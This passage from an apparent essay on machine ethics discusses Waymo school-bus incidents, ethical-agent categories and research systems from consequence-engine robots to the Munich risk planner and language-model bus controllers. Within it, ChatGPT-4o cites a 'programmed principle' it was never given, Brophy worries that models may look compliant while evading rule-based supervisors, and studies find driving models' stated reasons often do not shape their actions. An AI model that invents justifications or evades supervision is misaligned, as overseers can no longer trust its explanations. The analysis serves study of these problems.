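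The district asked Waymo to stop running its cars while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused. The pause would have been a limit like keeping cars out of the snow, and would have needed no new software. Waymo has used other measures of this kind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, on cars that entered freeway construction zones, describes a remedy that combines better software with "additional operational protocols".

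There is a case for the refusal. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it cited its cars' low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If the rate is also low near schools, taking robotaxis off the road at school hours could leave children facing more dangerous drivers. But Waymo could have kept nearly all of that benefit by taking its cars off only the bus routes for a few weeks, until it knew whether the correction worked.

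### Did the correction work?

Violations continued after November 17. The Austin district's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) documents one of these later cases. On January 12, an empty Waymo on East Oltorf Street in Austin met an oncoming school bus that had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

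This differs from the fault behind the recall. The car stopped as it should have, and it set off because a person gave it a wrong answer. The correction may therefore have worked as designed without preventing this violation. Still, Waymo's engineers had decided to let the car proceed after a single reply. They could have made it stay stopped whenever its cameras showed a probable stop arm, whatever the remote worker said. The car would sometimes have waited a few seconds unnecessarily, but setting off at the wrong time could kill a child.

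Six vehicles passed that bus, one Waymo and five cars driven by humans. Waymo's claim to do better than human drivers is therefore plausible, but human driving is a low standard. The law requires every driver to stop, and a company that can write that requirement into its software has less excuse for failing to stop than a distracted commuter does.

On November 6, 2026, the regulator opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the filing. It refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and states that "a majority" of those identified in the earlier evaluation occurred after November 17, 2025. The regulator will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding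 that the remedy failed.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer the regulator's questions and that it welcomed discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

That most of the incidents came after the correction may not be as bad for Waymo as it sounds, because the period after it was much longer. If its cars had passed 12 buses in the eight weeks before the correction and 15 in the year after, most of the incidents would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had fallen by about 80%. Bot Mutiny notes that the filing keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't work out the real rate.

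Waymo's reply is also less conclusive than it sounds, because a car can break the law without receiving a citation and few school buses run in the summer. But the bus on East Oltorf Street had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. If other Austin buses have them too, frequent violations would have been hard to miss. The most likely explanation is that Waymo's cars improved, but after November 17 and not through the first correction alone.

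### How slowly should a car drive near a school?

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica. It was traveling at 17 mph, well under the 25 mph limit, and was not disobeying a school bus's stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says that the collision happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution".

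Waymo said that the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the braking was excellent, but the car may still have been going too fast before she appeared.

Under the assumptions used earlier for the Cruise crash (hard braking on a dry road after a quarter of a second), a car needs about 18 feet to stop from 17 mph, 15 feet from 15 mph and 8 feet from 10 mph. A car that has braked down to 6 mph needs about another foot and a half to stop. By these rough figures, a Waymo doing 15 mph would have stopped before it reached the place where she was hit.

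Driving at 10 mph instead of 17 mph would have added only 22 seconds over two 400-foot blocks. The car was empty, so only the people behind it would have been delayed. With children nearby and parked vehicles hiding the curb, 17 mph looks too fast.

That judgment is easier to make about one street than to turn into a setting for every street. A child can run out from behind a parked car anywhere, but a robotaxi that crawled past every parked car would be too slow to be useful. California law forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent, whatever the posted limit, but the car's planning software needs a specific speed. Engineers could choose, say, 12 mph within two blocks of a school at drop-off time when parked vehicles block the view. The car would need only a map, a clock and its sensors to follow this rule. A city can also choose the number, since California allows limits of 15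 mph near some schools.

Built-in ethics can deal with vague duties as well as clear ones, provided that someone turns the duty into a setting beforehand. It works badly in situations that nobody foresaw, but designers can foresee a street full of children outside a school on a weekday morning.

### Does a learned driving system count as implicit?

Parts of a modern driving system have no written setting for things like how much room to leave a cyclist. Software that learns to drive in simulation, with a penalty for getting too close to pedestrians, may come to leave cyclists four feet even though no one specified that distance. Moor wrote that an implicit agent's virtue comes from its hardware or programming, not from habit. A tendency that software acquires over millions of simulated miles is arguably closer to a habit than to the balance check programmed into a cash machine.

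The system can still be an implicit agent, because training is part of design. Engineers chose the penalty, the simulated streets and the tests the software had to pass before it carried passengers. If they raised the penalty to make pedestrians safer, they built in an ethical consideration, even though nobody could locate it in the finished software.

The case for calling a car ethical by design is weaker when its software learns by imitating human drivers. The software may keep away from children only because the drivers it copied did, without any engineer having thought about children. It may also copy the drivers' faults. For example, software that learned about school buses from the other five drivers on East Oltorf Street would have learned to drive past them.

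A sensible test is whether anyone selected for the behaviour. Software is implicitly ethical in some respect if its makers rewarded or checked for the relevant behaviour and would not have released the software without it. If the behaviour is just a lucky result of the data, the car is only an impact agent in that respect. By this test, a car could be an implicit agent in how it treats pedestrians who walk but only an impact agent in how it treats wheelchair users, if nobody had tested how it behaves around them.

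Design always depends on history, so two cars with identical software could belong to different categories, odd as that seems, because one company tested for cyclists and the other was lucky. History also distinguishes a speed bump from a pothole that happens to slow traffic. It matters in practice too, because a company that tests for a behaviour is likely to notice when an update removes it. Waymo's August 2025 release changed its cars' forecasts and therefore how they behaved at school buses. Thorough testing with stopped buses beforehand might well have exposed the problem.

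Engineers can also add a written rule to a learned system, such as a ban on passing a school bus with its stop arm extended. That would be implicit ethics even by Czyszczoń's narrower standard of hard-coded constraints. But a rule works only if the car has the facts right. On East Oltorf Street, a ban on passing active school buses would have made no difference if the car still accepted a remote worker's incorrect report that the signals were off.

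## How are robots and cars made to weigh ethical considerations?

Software can weigh an ethical consideration only if someone has put it into a form the software can compute with. Researchers have tried danger scores, ranked rules, a risk figure for each person on the road, and written principles that a language model reads. To pass Moor's test for an explicit ethical agent, a machine must represent such considerations and use them to decide what to do in varied situations, including when the considerations conflict.

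### Robots that simulate the result of each action

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) consider a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. They give the robot four possible actions and score the danger each would pose to both parties, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
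| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot protects itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for her. In this example, it moves ahead and to the right, although two of the other actions carry no danger for the robot.

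The scores come from a "consequence engine", a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that runs alongside the ordinary control software. Twice a second, it tests about 30 possible moves, simulating 10 seconds ahead for each.

The team tested this on e-pucks, wheeled robots small enough to hold in one hand. One robot had the consequence engine, and another stood in for the person. The second robot could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, a 60 cm square that existed only in software. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and the simulation ran on a laptop.

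When the ethical robot was alone, it steered around the hole every time. With the second robot present, it left its route in every run, intercepted the other robot, and carried on to its goal. The rescue worked because the second robot's own obstacle avoidance made it turn away. A person looking at her phone might not turn, in which case the robot would have to bump into her. Winfield (2025) says the team later ran the experiment with NAO robots, small humanoids.

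In the third trial, two robots headed for the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the ethical robot saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it had enough time to save at least one. Winfield's blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), explains that the robot sometimes "dithers", starting towards one robot and then turning when it detects the danger to the other. The engine restarted its calculation every half second, and the rule did not favour finishing a rescue already under way.

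Winfield's team had deliberately given the robot no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide on such a rule. It is reasonable to leave the question of whom to save to ethicists, but the robot could have avoided dithering without an answer to it. Since saving either one is better than saving neither, it could have picked one at random and stuck to its choice.

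The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield quotes in Robohub, judged the robot "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration", namely consequences, but not of choosing the right action all things considered. On that reading, it barely passes Moor's test, because it keeps a separate score for the person and acts on it, even at some risk to itself. But it handles only one kind of danger and does very little weighing. The person's score always comes first, so the robot would drive into the hole and wreck itself to reduce the person's danger from 1 to 0.

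Critics call robots that rescue people merely "safety plus" machines. Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019) reply in *Machine Ethics: The Design and Governance of Ethical AI and Autonomous Systems* that intention is what makes a rescue ethical, and that the robot embodies its designers' good intentions. This reply doesn't help much, because designers' good intentions are also what make a machine an *implicit* ethical agent. A better reply is that the robot compares each action's effects on somebody else with its effects on the robot itself, which a machine that stops whenever a person steps in front of it does not do.

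### Ranked principles for an unmanned aircraft

No number of trials can show that a robot will always follow its rule. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) therefore applies formal verification to a consequence engine. Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that software meets a specification. One form of it, model checking, examines every possible run of a model of the system, not just a sample.

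The same approach can check a machine that must balance several principles. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues wrote software to control an unmanned aircraft. In normal flight, it follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the aviation equivalent of traffic law. If those plans fail or run out, it gets new ones from a separate planner. Each new plan comes with a list of the ethical principles it might violate, and the software uses a ranking to pick the least bad plan.

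In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights. Turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting an airport worker. Going straight risks hitting a manned aircraft crossing the runway. The ranking treats damage to the aircraft itself as the least serious violation, followed by damage to airport equipment, a collision with people and, worst of all, a collision with a manned aircraft. The software chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious, so the aircraft turns left.

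If the worst violations in two plans are equally serious, the choice depends on their lesser violations. In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has to land in a field with power lines, in a field with people in it, or on an empty public road. It first rejects the field with people. Both other options risk damaging critical infrastructure, but landing in the field with power lines also endangers objects on the ground and the aircraft itself, so the aircraft lands on the road.

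The ranking can also override the law. When another aircraft approaches head-on, the software first turns its own aircraft right, as the Rules of the Air require. If the intruder keeps coming, the software turns left, because it ranks breaking the rule as less serious than a collision.

This method is weak because it records only whether a plan might violate a principle, not how likely or severe the violation would be. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person counts the same as near certainty, so the aircraft would take down a power line to avoid either one.

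### What does the proof guarantee?

For the intruder scenario, the researchers checked every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. Each check covered 54 states and took less than half a minute. They proved that whenever the chosen plan violates a principle, every untried plan violates one at least as serious.

The proof guarantees that the software follows its ranking, but not that the information it receives is correct. In the prototype, simple stand-ins written for each scenario supplied the plans and their lists of violations. If a real planner listed a field as empty when a family was picnicking there, the aircraft could land on them without contradicting the proof. The researchers also assumed that the designers knew every type of situation in advance.

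The proof also doesn't guarantee that the ranking is right. For example, the paper's printed code for the brake failure numbers the four principles in the opposite order from the text, which makes hitting a manned aircraft the *least* serious violation. This is probably a mistake in the listing, since the code for the intruder scenario numbers them correctly. But software that used the printed numbers would steer at the manned aircraft, and a proof that it always follows its ranking would still be valid.

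A principle that looks sensible can also lead a machine to the wrong decision. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that they programmed with the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology. One of its conditions is that a bad effect may not be the means to a good one. In a fire at night, the home was supposed to turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave. The programmers had given the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. But people needed the lights to see their way out, which made a bad effect (using electricity) the means to a good one (escaping), so the software ruled out the evacuation.

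The home had applied its principle correctly. Its builders at first could not agree how to fix the problem, though they now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on. Dennis and Fisher conclude that having stakeholders approve a machine's values is not enough, since few people would have spotted this consequence. They recommend also checking the machine against scenarios where the right answer is clear. For example, a home should evacuate its occupants in any fire, day or night, and an aircraft should land on a road only if no empty field is available. Such checks are valuable but can catch errors only in situations that somebody thought to describe.

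The aircraft software passes Moor's test more clearly than Winfield's robot does, because it represents several principles and has a method for resolving conflicts between them. But it uses these principles only when its ordinary plans have failed. Otherwise it is an implicit ethical agent, following plans that its designers have already checked.

### The Munich planner: who should bear the risk?

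A ranking that ignores probability would be nearly useless on a road, where almost every movement carries a slight risk to someone. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner developed at the Technical University of Munich that makes risk central.

They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

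R = p × H

The planner rates harm from 0 (nobody is hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). It estimates harm from the speeds and masses of those involved and the angle and place of impact, using a model fitted to US crash records. It uses separate models for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The planner is designed to ignore age and gender, and it does not count damage to property.

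At each step, the software generates many possible trajectories (paths with speeds) and calculates the risk that each would impose on every road user. It sets aside any trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better one exists. It then takes the trajectory with the lowest cost and starts again. In ordinary driving the cost also includes comfort and progress towards the destination, but if no trajectory is acceptable, only risk counts. The cost of risk is:

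J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Each w is a weight, and each of the other terms expresses a principle:

- J_B, total risk, is the average of everyone's risk.
- J_E, equality, is the average difference in risk between any two road users.
- J_M, protection of the worst off, is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely. The planner raises it to a power γ (at least 1), which makes it smaller.
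- J_R, responsibility, is a deduction for risk to people who are themselves responsible for the danger.

Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger is already beside a cyclist when an oncoming car comes around a bend. Only two trajectories remain, and both exceed the maximum acceptable risk. If the robotaxi keeps right, it has a 1% chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.6 to her and none to the passenger. If it keeps left, it has a 2% chance of hitting the oncoming car, with a harm of 0.2 to the passenger and 0.2 to the other driver. This example leaves out responsibility and sets γ to 10. All figures below are in thousandths.

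| | Keep right | Keep left |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the robotaxi's passenger | 0 | 4 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 6 | 0 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 4 |
| Total risk (average) | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Equality (average difference) | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Worst off (greatest harm, reduced) | 6.0 | Almost 0 |

If only total risk counts, the robotaxi keeps right, because the total risk is 2.0 on the right and 2.7 on the left. If all three principles have a weight of 1, keeping right scores 12.0 and keeping left scores 5.3, so the robotaxi picks the lower score and keeps left. If only total risk and equality count, it switches to keeping left once equality has more than half the weight of total risk. Whether the car endangers the cyclist or the two people in cars therefore depends on the weights people give it.

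The power γ also acts as a weight. At γ = 1, the worst-off term would be 600 for keeping right and 200 for keeping left, which would far outweigh everything else in the table. Geisslinger and colleagues do not recommend values for the weights or for the maximum acceptable risk. They think a social consensus among all road users should determine these values.

### Two problems with the formula

Equality can be a reason to make people worse off without helping anyone. Suppose that one trajectory gives the three road users risks of 0, 6 and 0, and another gives each of them a risk of 6. The first has an average risk of 2 and an average difference between road users of 4, while the second has an average risk of 6 and an average difference of 0. If total risk and equality have equal weights, the two trajectories tie at 6. If equality had slightly more weight, and the greatest possible harm were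 the same in both, the planner would choose the second trajectory, which puts two more people in danger without making the cyclist any safer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. The simplest protection is to keep the weight of equality well below that of total risk.

The responsibility term is meant to give less weight to a person's risk if, say, he runs into the road illegally. It also slightly discounts motorists' risk because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic. As printed, the formula can make the planner try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit, which Geisslinger and colleagues say it never does. This is because the total-risk term divides each person's risk by the number of road users, but the responsibility term does not. With three road users and a responsibility of 0.5, the first term adds a third of the person's risk to the cost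 and the second subtracts half of it. Putting him in more danger would therefore lower the overall cost, unless the other terms offset the reduction. Dividing both terms by the number of road users would solve this.

It is hard for a car to judge responsibility because, as Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge, a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing from an attacker.

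### What happened in the simulations?

The researchers left responsibility out of their tests because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They ran the ethical planner, with equal weights, through 2,000 traffic scenarios and compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard planner that did not consider risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car faced about the same risk with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, while pedestrians, cyclists and other road users faced much less.

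In the simulated accidents, however, the ethical and selfish planners did similar amounts of harm to pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers plausibly attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. Still, the ethical planner's advantage for pedestrians appears mainly in its own risk estimates, which it was designed to reduce.

The Munich planner nevertheless has a strong claim to be an explicit ethical agent. It represents how each trajectory would affect each person and applies principles of fairness that can conflict, both in everyday driving and in emergencies. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating Ethical Principles into AI Systems*, says that companies create "artificial moral agents" when they program such decisions in advance. In Moor's terms, that is right only if the program itself then uses the ethical considerations. A car that merely keeps a fixed distance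 from cyclists is an implicit agent, even though somebody also chose that distance in advance.

### Learning reasons from a judge

The designs described so far are "top-down", meaning that programmers write an ethical theory or set of principles into the machine. "Bottom-up" designs learn ethical behaviour from data, and hybrids combine the two. One early hybrid, the GenEth system by Anderson and Anderson, derives a general principle from cases that an ethicist has judged. The Andersons have used it to guide a robot that cares for elderly people.

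Programmers can use reinforcement learning to reward a machine for good behaviour. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, objects that this approach judges actions purely by their consequences, which commits the machine to one disputed family of ethical theories. She proposes an agent that learns reasons as well as rewards.

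Her simulated agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. There may be people on the bridge, whom it could knock into the river, and people in the water, who will drown unless it rescues them. At first it may ignore the moral relevance of a drowning person and carry on with its delivery. A "moral judge" then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds a rule that if someone is in the water, there is an obligation to rescue them. It can learn in the same way not to push people off the bridge, and which obligation comes first when it cannot meet both.

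Separate parts of the software then carry out these obligations. A safety filter can block movements that would push someone off the bridge, while a trained neural network can steer the agent to a person in the water. In the experiments, the moral judge was a program with fixed rules, so the agent learned rules that a programmer had already written. With a real panel of judges, the agent would also have to handle disagreement among them.

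Dargasz reports that the agent learned its obligations and acted on them. It passes Moor's test, and anyone can read its reasons in its list of rules, which is a great advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. But those reasons can still be bad. Dargasz suggests that if an agent has learned that rescue comes first, it is arguably reasoning soundly when it pushes one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning. Most people would want to know whether the person it pushed can be saved too. A fixed priority between two rules cannot take that into account, and Dargasz herself discusses the objection that her framework neglects consequences and their probabilities.

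### When should a robot abandon its task?

A rescue robot on its way to one victim may pass another. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five designs for such a robot, four of which may depart from the assigned task for moral reasons.

- The amoral agent goes straight to the assigned victim.
- The utilitarian agent picks up other victims if that raises a score based mainly on lives saved and lost.
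- The deontic agent, named after the Greek for duty, keeps to its task but obeys a rule against entering hazardous areas.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent picks up extra victims and obeys the rule.
- The dutiful agent does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

The researchers ran all five agents through 1,000 random scenarios on a simulated grid with five victims and five hazardous areas. In one version, crossing a hazard broke the rule but took no extra time. The amoral agent then rescued its assigned victim every time, the deontic and dutiful agents did so in 81% of scenarios, the utilitarian agent in 63% and the utilitarian-deontic agent in 51%. The dutiful agent also saved more people overall than the utilitarian-deontic agent, 1.54 on average against 1.36.

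The dutiful agent, which keeps its promise to one victim, saves more lives in total than the agents with "utilitarian" in their names. Those agents compare the current score with the score once an extra victim is on board, so they miss any death that the detour causes later. A real utilitarian would count that death. The dutiful agent does better partly because checking on its assigned victim makes it predict further ahead. A similar check might have stopped Winfield's robot from abandoning a rescue it had just begun.

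In 19% of scenarios, the deontic agent failed to save a victim whom the amoral agent reached by driving through a hazard. When crossing a hazard also took extra time, the deontic agent did better, succeeding in 81% of scenarios against the amoral agent's 73%. Whether avoiding hazards is a good rule therefore depends on what the hazard does. If it only scratches the paint, the agent should drive through it to save a life.

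All the agents except the amoral one change what they do based on at least one ethical consideration. The dutiful agent passes Moor's test most clearly, since it weighs lives, a prohibition and a commitment. Calling it a "rebel" is a slight exaggeration, because it can depart from its user's instructions only in ways that its programmers allowed.

### A bus run by a language model

A language model can discuss almost any moral problem, so it may offer the range that the other designs lack. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) imagines a driverless public bus in which a language model makes the decisions. He argues that older standards for ethical machines, such as full transparency and predictability, do not suit language models, because nobody can trace their decisions to explicit rules. He proposes ten criteria that mostly concern behaviour.

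Four of the criteria concern the quality of the machine's decisions. It should act in line with widely accepted norms (moral concordance), respond to the details of a situation (context sensitivity), stick to its values (normative integrity) and acknowledge reasonable disagreement (metaethical awareness). It should also withstand manipulation (systemic resilience), accept correction (corrigibility), give useful explanations (partial transparency) and work without constant supervision (functional autonomy). Moral imagination means finding good responses to new problems, and trustworthiness depends largely on meeting the other criteria.

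On July 16, 2025, Brophy described six situations to ChatGPT-4o and asked what the bus would do. For a passenger in a wheelchair at a snowy stop, it sensibly answered that the bus would lower the ramp and wait up to two minutes. In another situation, the brakes failed and the bus had to swerve into either five jaywalking students or a woman with a stroller in a marked pedestrian zone. ChatGPT-4o answered that the bus would hit the students, citing a "programmed principle" that people who break traffic rules accept more risk, although Brophy's instructions contained no such principle.

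Discussing the same case, Brophy gives a sample explanation that prioritises minimising casualties, which would mean swerving the other way. His criteria apparently allow both answers. He says that a machine's judgments need only stay within the range that people can defend. That standard is reasonable for deciding the length of a stop, but it is a weak constraint on a bus that is about to kill someone.

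The test is also weak evidence of whether the model meets the criteria. Brophy gave the model the criteria in advance and told it which ones to demonstrate in each situation, and it listed those as demonstrated. It answered in text with no time limit, whereas the bus in the brake-failure case had less than a second to respond. It described equipment and events that nobody had mentioned, including an intrusion detector that had reacted within 3.2 seconds.

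ChatGPT-4o represented ethical considerations in its answers and covered a wider range of situations than any other system. But it did not control a bus in the test; at most, it advised an imaginary vehicle. Brophy also accepts that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision. A good answer is not necessarily evidence of ethical reasoning.

### Robots with a written constitution

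Google DeepMind has used written rules with real robots. Its AutoRT system, announced in January 2024, used AI models to describe what a robot's camera saw and suggest tasks for the robot. A "robot constitution" set out which suggestions the language model should reject. The constitution began with a version of Asimov's first law, then forbade tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Over seven months, the system ran 52 robots in office buildings and completed about 77,000 trials.

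AutoRT is much closer to practical use than a simulated grid, but the rules in its constitution mostly avoid ethical conflicts instead of resolving them. For example, a rule against tasks involving people prevents a robot from hurting someone by handing her a hot drink, but also from helping her. Google DeepMind also made the robots stop if the force on their joints passed a limit, and had a human supervisor keep them in sight with a switch to turn them off. These safeguards are ordinary examples of implicit ethics. The constitution brings AutoRT closer to an explicit agent because the language model applies a rule about harm to tasks that nobody listed in advance, but the rules give the model few ethical considerations to weigh.

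In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a way to generate such constitutions from images and hospital injury reports, along with a set of test questions called ASIMOV. With the best constitution, the AI's answers agreed with human judgments 84.3% of the time. The test did not measure how robots act, and an error rate of about one in six would be far too high for a robot in a care home.

Brophy doubts that a rule-based system can supervise a language model, because the model may learn to look compliant or find ways around the rules. This is a serious problem if the supervisor checks only the model's explanations, but less so if it checks the movement itself. For example, a program can measure whether a proposed path comes too close to a cyclist, regardless of why the language model suggested it.

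### From simulation to the street

None of these systems is in public service. They also differ in how much of the real world they had to deal with.

| System | Where it ran | Where its facts came from |
|---|---|---|
| Winfield's robots | On small robots in a laboratory | A tracking system; the experimenters supplied the hole |
| Verified aircraft software | In a software prototype | Stand-in planners written for each scenario |
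| Munich planner | In simulated traffic | The simulator, plus predictions of other road users' paths |
| Reason-based delivery agent | On a simulated bridge | The simulator |
| Moral rebel agents | On a simulated grid | The simulator |
| Brophy's bus | In a text conversation | Written descriptions |
| AutoRT | On robots in offices, under supervision | Cameras and an AI model that described the scene |

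In 2019, Winfield, Michael and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories, and of no explicit ethical agent in real-world use. One of the five was a robot that sat in on conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser. If the adviser suggested a medicine that had caused a reaction before, the robot could warn that the medicine might not be safe.

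That robot needed only a medical record and a cue that the adviser had mentioned medicine. A care robot in someone's home would have to work out much more for itself. Winfield, Michael and colleagues point out that it must detect that a person is at risk and identify the risk, and that the same hazard is more dangerous for a frail person than for a fit one. A nurse's presence could also change the right response. Ethical reasoning cannot make up for a mistake about any of these facts, just as a written rule could not have corrected the false report on East Oltorf Street.

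## How could an observer tell whether a machine reasons about ethics?

Winfield's team knew how their robot chose between actions because they had written the software. Passengers, regulators and courts usually cannot read a machine's software, and if the machine learned its behaviour from data, reading the software may not help much. They have to judge from what the machine does and any explanations it produces.

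### Moor's test

Moor proposed in 2007 that people should judge robots much as they judge one another. An examiner could compare a robot's decisions with what people think it should do in the same situations, or ask the robot to justify its decisions. Moor expected justifications to be more convincing evidence, because the standards for ethical decisions are fuzzy and reasonable people disagree about the answers. Justifications at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers would be evidence that the robot is competent in the area tested.

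A robot's competence would not settle whether people should let it decide. A woman might want to choose her own dinner even if a robot could pick the right one for her. But Moor thought a robot might one day distribute disaster aid more fairly than the people who mishandled relief after Hurricane Katrina.

The test relies on Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats the robot as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasts this with the design stance, which uses knowledge of what the parts are for, and the physical stance, which uses the laws of nature. An engineer repairing a robot needs the design or physical stance, but Moor considered both too cumbersome for judging the robot's decisions as a whole.

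The intentional stance can't separate explicit ethical agents from implicit ones, however. A pedestrian can predict well what a robotaxi will do by supposing that it "wants" to avoid hitting her, even if the software treats her only as an obstacle. Moor's test measures how good a machine's decisions and justifications are, but a machine could do well on it without having used the justifications to decide.

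### The Moral Turing Test

In 2000 Colin Allen and two colleagues discussed a more formal version of the idea, the Moral Turing Test. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its conversation from a human's. The moral version limits the conversation to questions of right and wrong.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried a version of the Moral Turing Test with the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 failed, because people identified which moral evaluations came from the computer more often than chance would predict. But people may have been able to tell because its answers seemed better than the human ones. Since a machine can fail this test by answering too well, the test measures resemblance to people rather than ethical ability.

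Newer models also do well on something close to Moor's standard. When leading models wrote marking schemes for the analysis of moral cases, they included 83–89% of the considerations in schemes written by people, according to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026). Moor called explicit ethical robots futuristic, but models can now give respectable moral justifications.

Philosophers disagree about what passing the Moral Turing Test would prove. Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends it as a sufficiency test, meaning that a machine that passes can act morally, but one that fails might also be able to. *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* objects that the test examines conversation about morality, when morality is mainly about action. For example, a robotaxi that discussed pedestrians' rights well but failed to yield to people in a crosswalk should not pass. Adding a driving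 test would answer that objection, but the robotaxi's driving might still be unrelated to what it says about ethics.

### One act fits many theories

An observer who sees a car slow down as it passes a child on the pavement cannot tell why from the slowing alone. The car may be minimising expected injuries, following a rule that drivers owe children special care, protecting its owner from a lawsuit, or keeping clear of anything that moves unpredictably.

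In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) draw on the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List's point that different ethical theories can recommend the same actions for different reasons. A record of a machine's actions, however long, is therefore compatible with several theories, and with the machine having no ethical theory at all. Asking the machine for its reasons doesn't help, they argue, because a machine that was good at rationalising could give ethical reasons for almost anything it did.

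Any finite set of observations fits many theories, in physics as much as in ethics, but scientists still make progress by choosing experiments on which rival theories disagree. A tester could compare how much room a car leaves when passing a child and when passing a plastic bollard of the same height. If it leaves both the same room, it probably isn't giving the child's safety any special weight. If it leaves the child more room, it may only be predicting that children dart about, so the next trial could use a child strapped into a parked pushchair. Such trials can rule out explanations one by one, but they can't separate two explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone could stage.

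### Do stated reasons produce the action?

Some experimental driving software now produces text giving reasons for its actions. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces text such as "stop to yield to the pedestrian", then a path. The text looks like the kind of justification Moor wanted, but *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that some designs generate the text and the path separately from the same visual information, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

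Researchers can test whether a vehicle's path depends on the model's stated reasoning by changing the text and leaving everything else alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models this way in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They reversed the stated decision, replaced it with one from another scene, or deleted the text, and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, since any change of wording can shift the path a little, and compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

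For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with dots moved the path by about 16% of the yardstick on average, while changing its meaning moved it by only about 3%. The path apparently depends on having some text in that position, but depends little on what the text means. In Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning had a larger effect, between 14% and 19%.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the cars went in their stated direction, left or right. On one set of scenes, AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 cases and Alpamayo-1.5 in 71 of 155, which is slightly worse than chance. The second figure may understate Alpamayo's consistency a little, because the researchers judged direction by the side on which the path ended. Alpamayo's text often describes a small nudge within the lane, so a nudge to the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction.

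*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study by Uber's autonomous vehicle lab, found the same reversal in a driving simulator. ORION's words matched its changes of speed better than Alpamayo-1.5's did. But when the researchers replaced ORION's text with the word "depicts" repeated over and over, the car's planned path over the next three seconds became 0.85 metres shorter, nearly twice the effect of a genuine text that had accompanied braking. Shuffling the words of that text made almost no difference.

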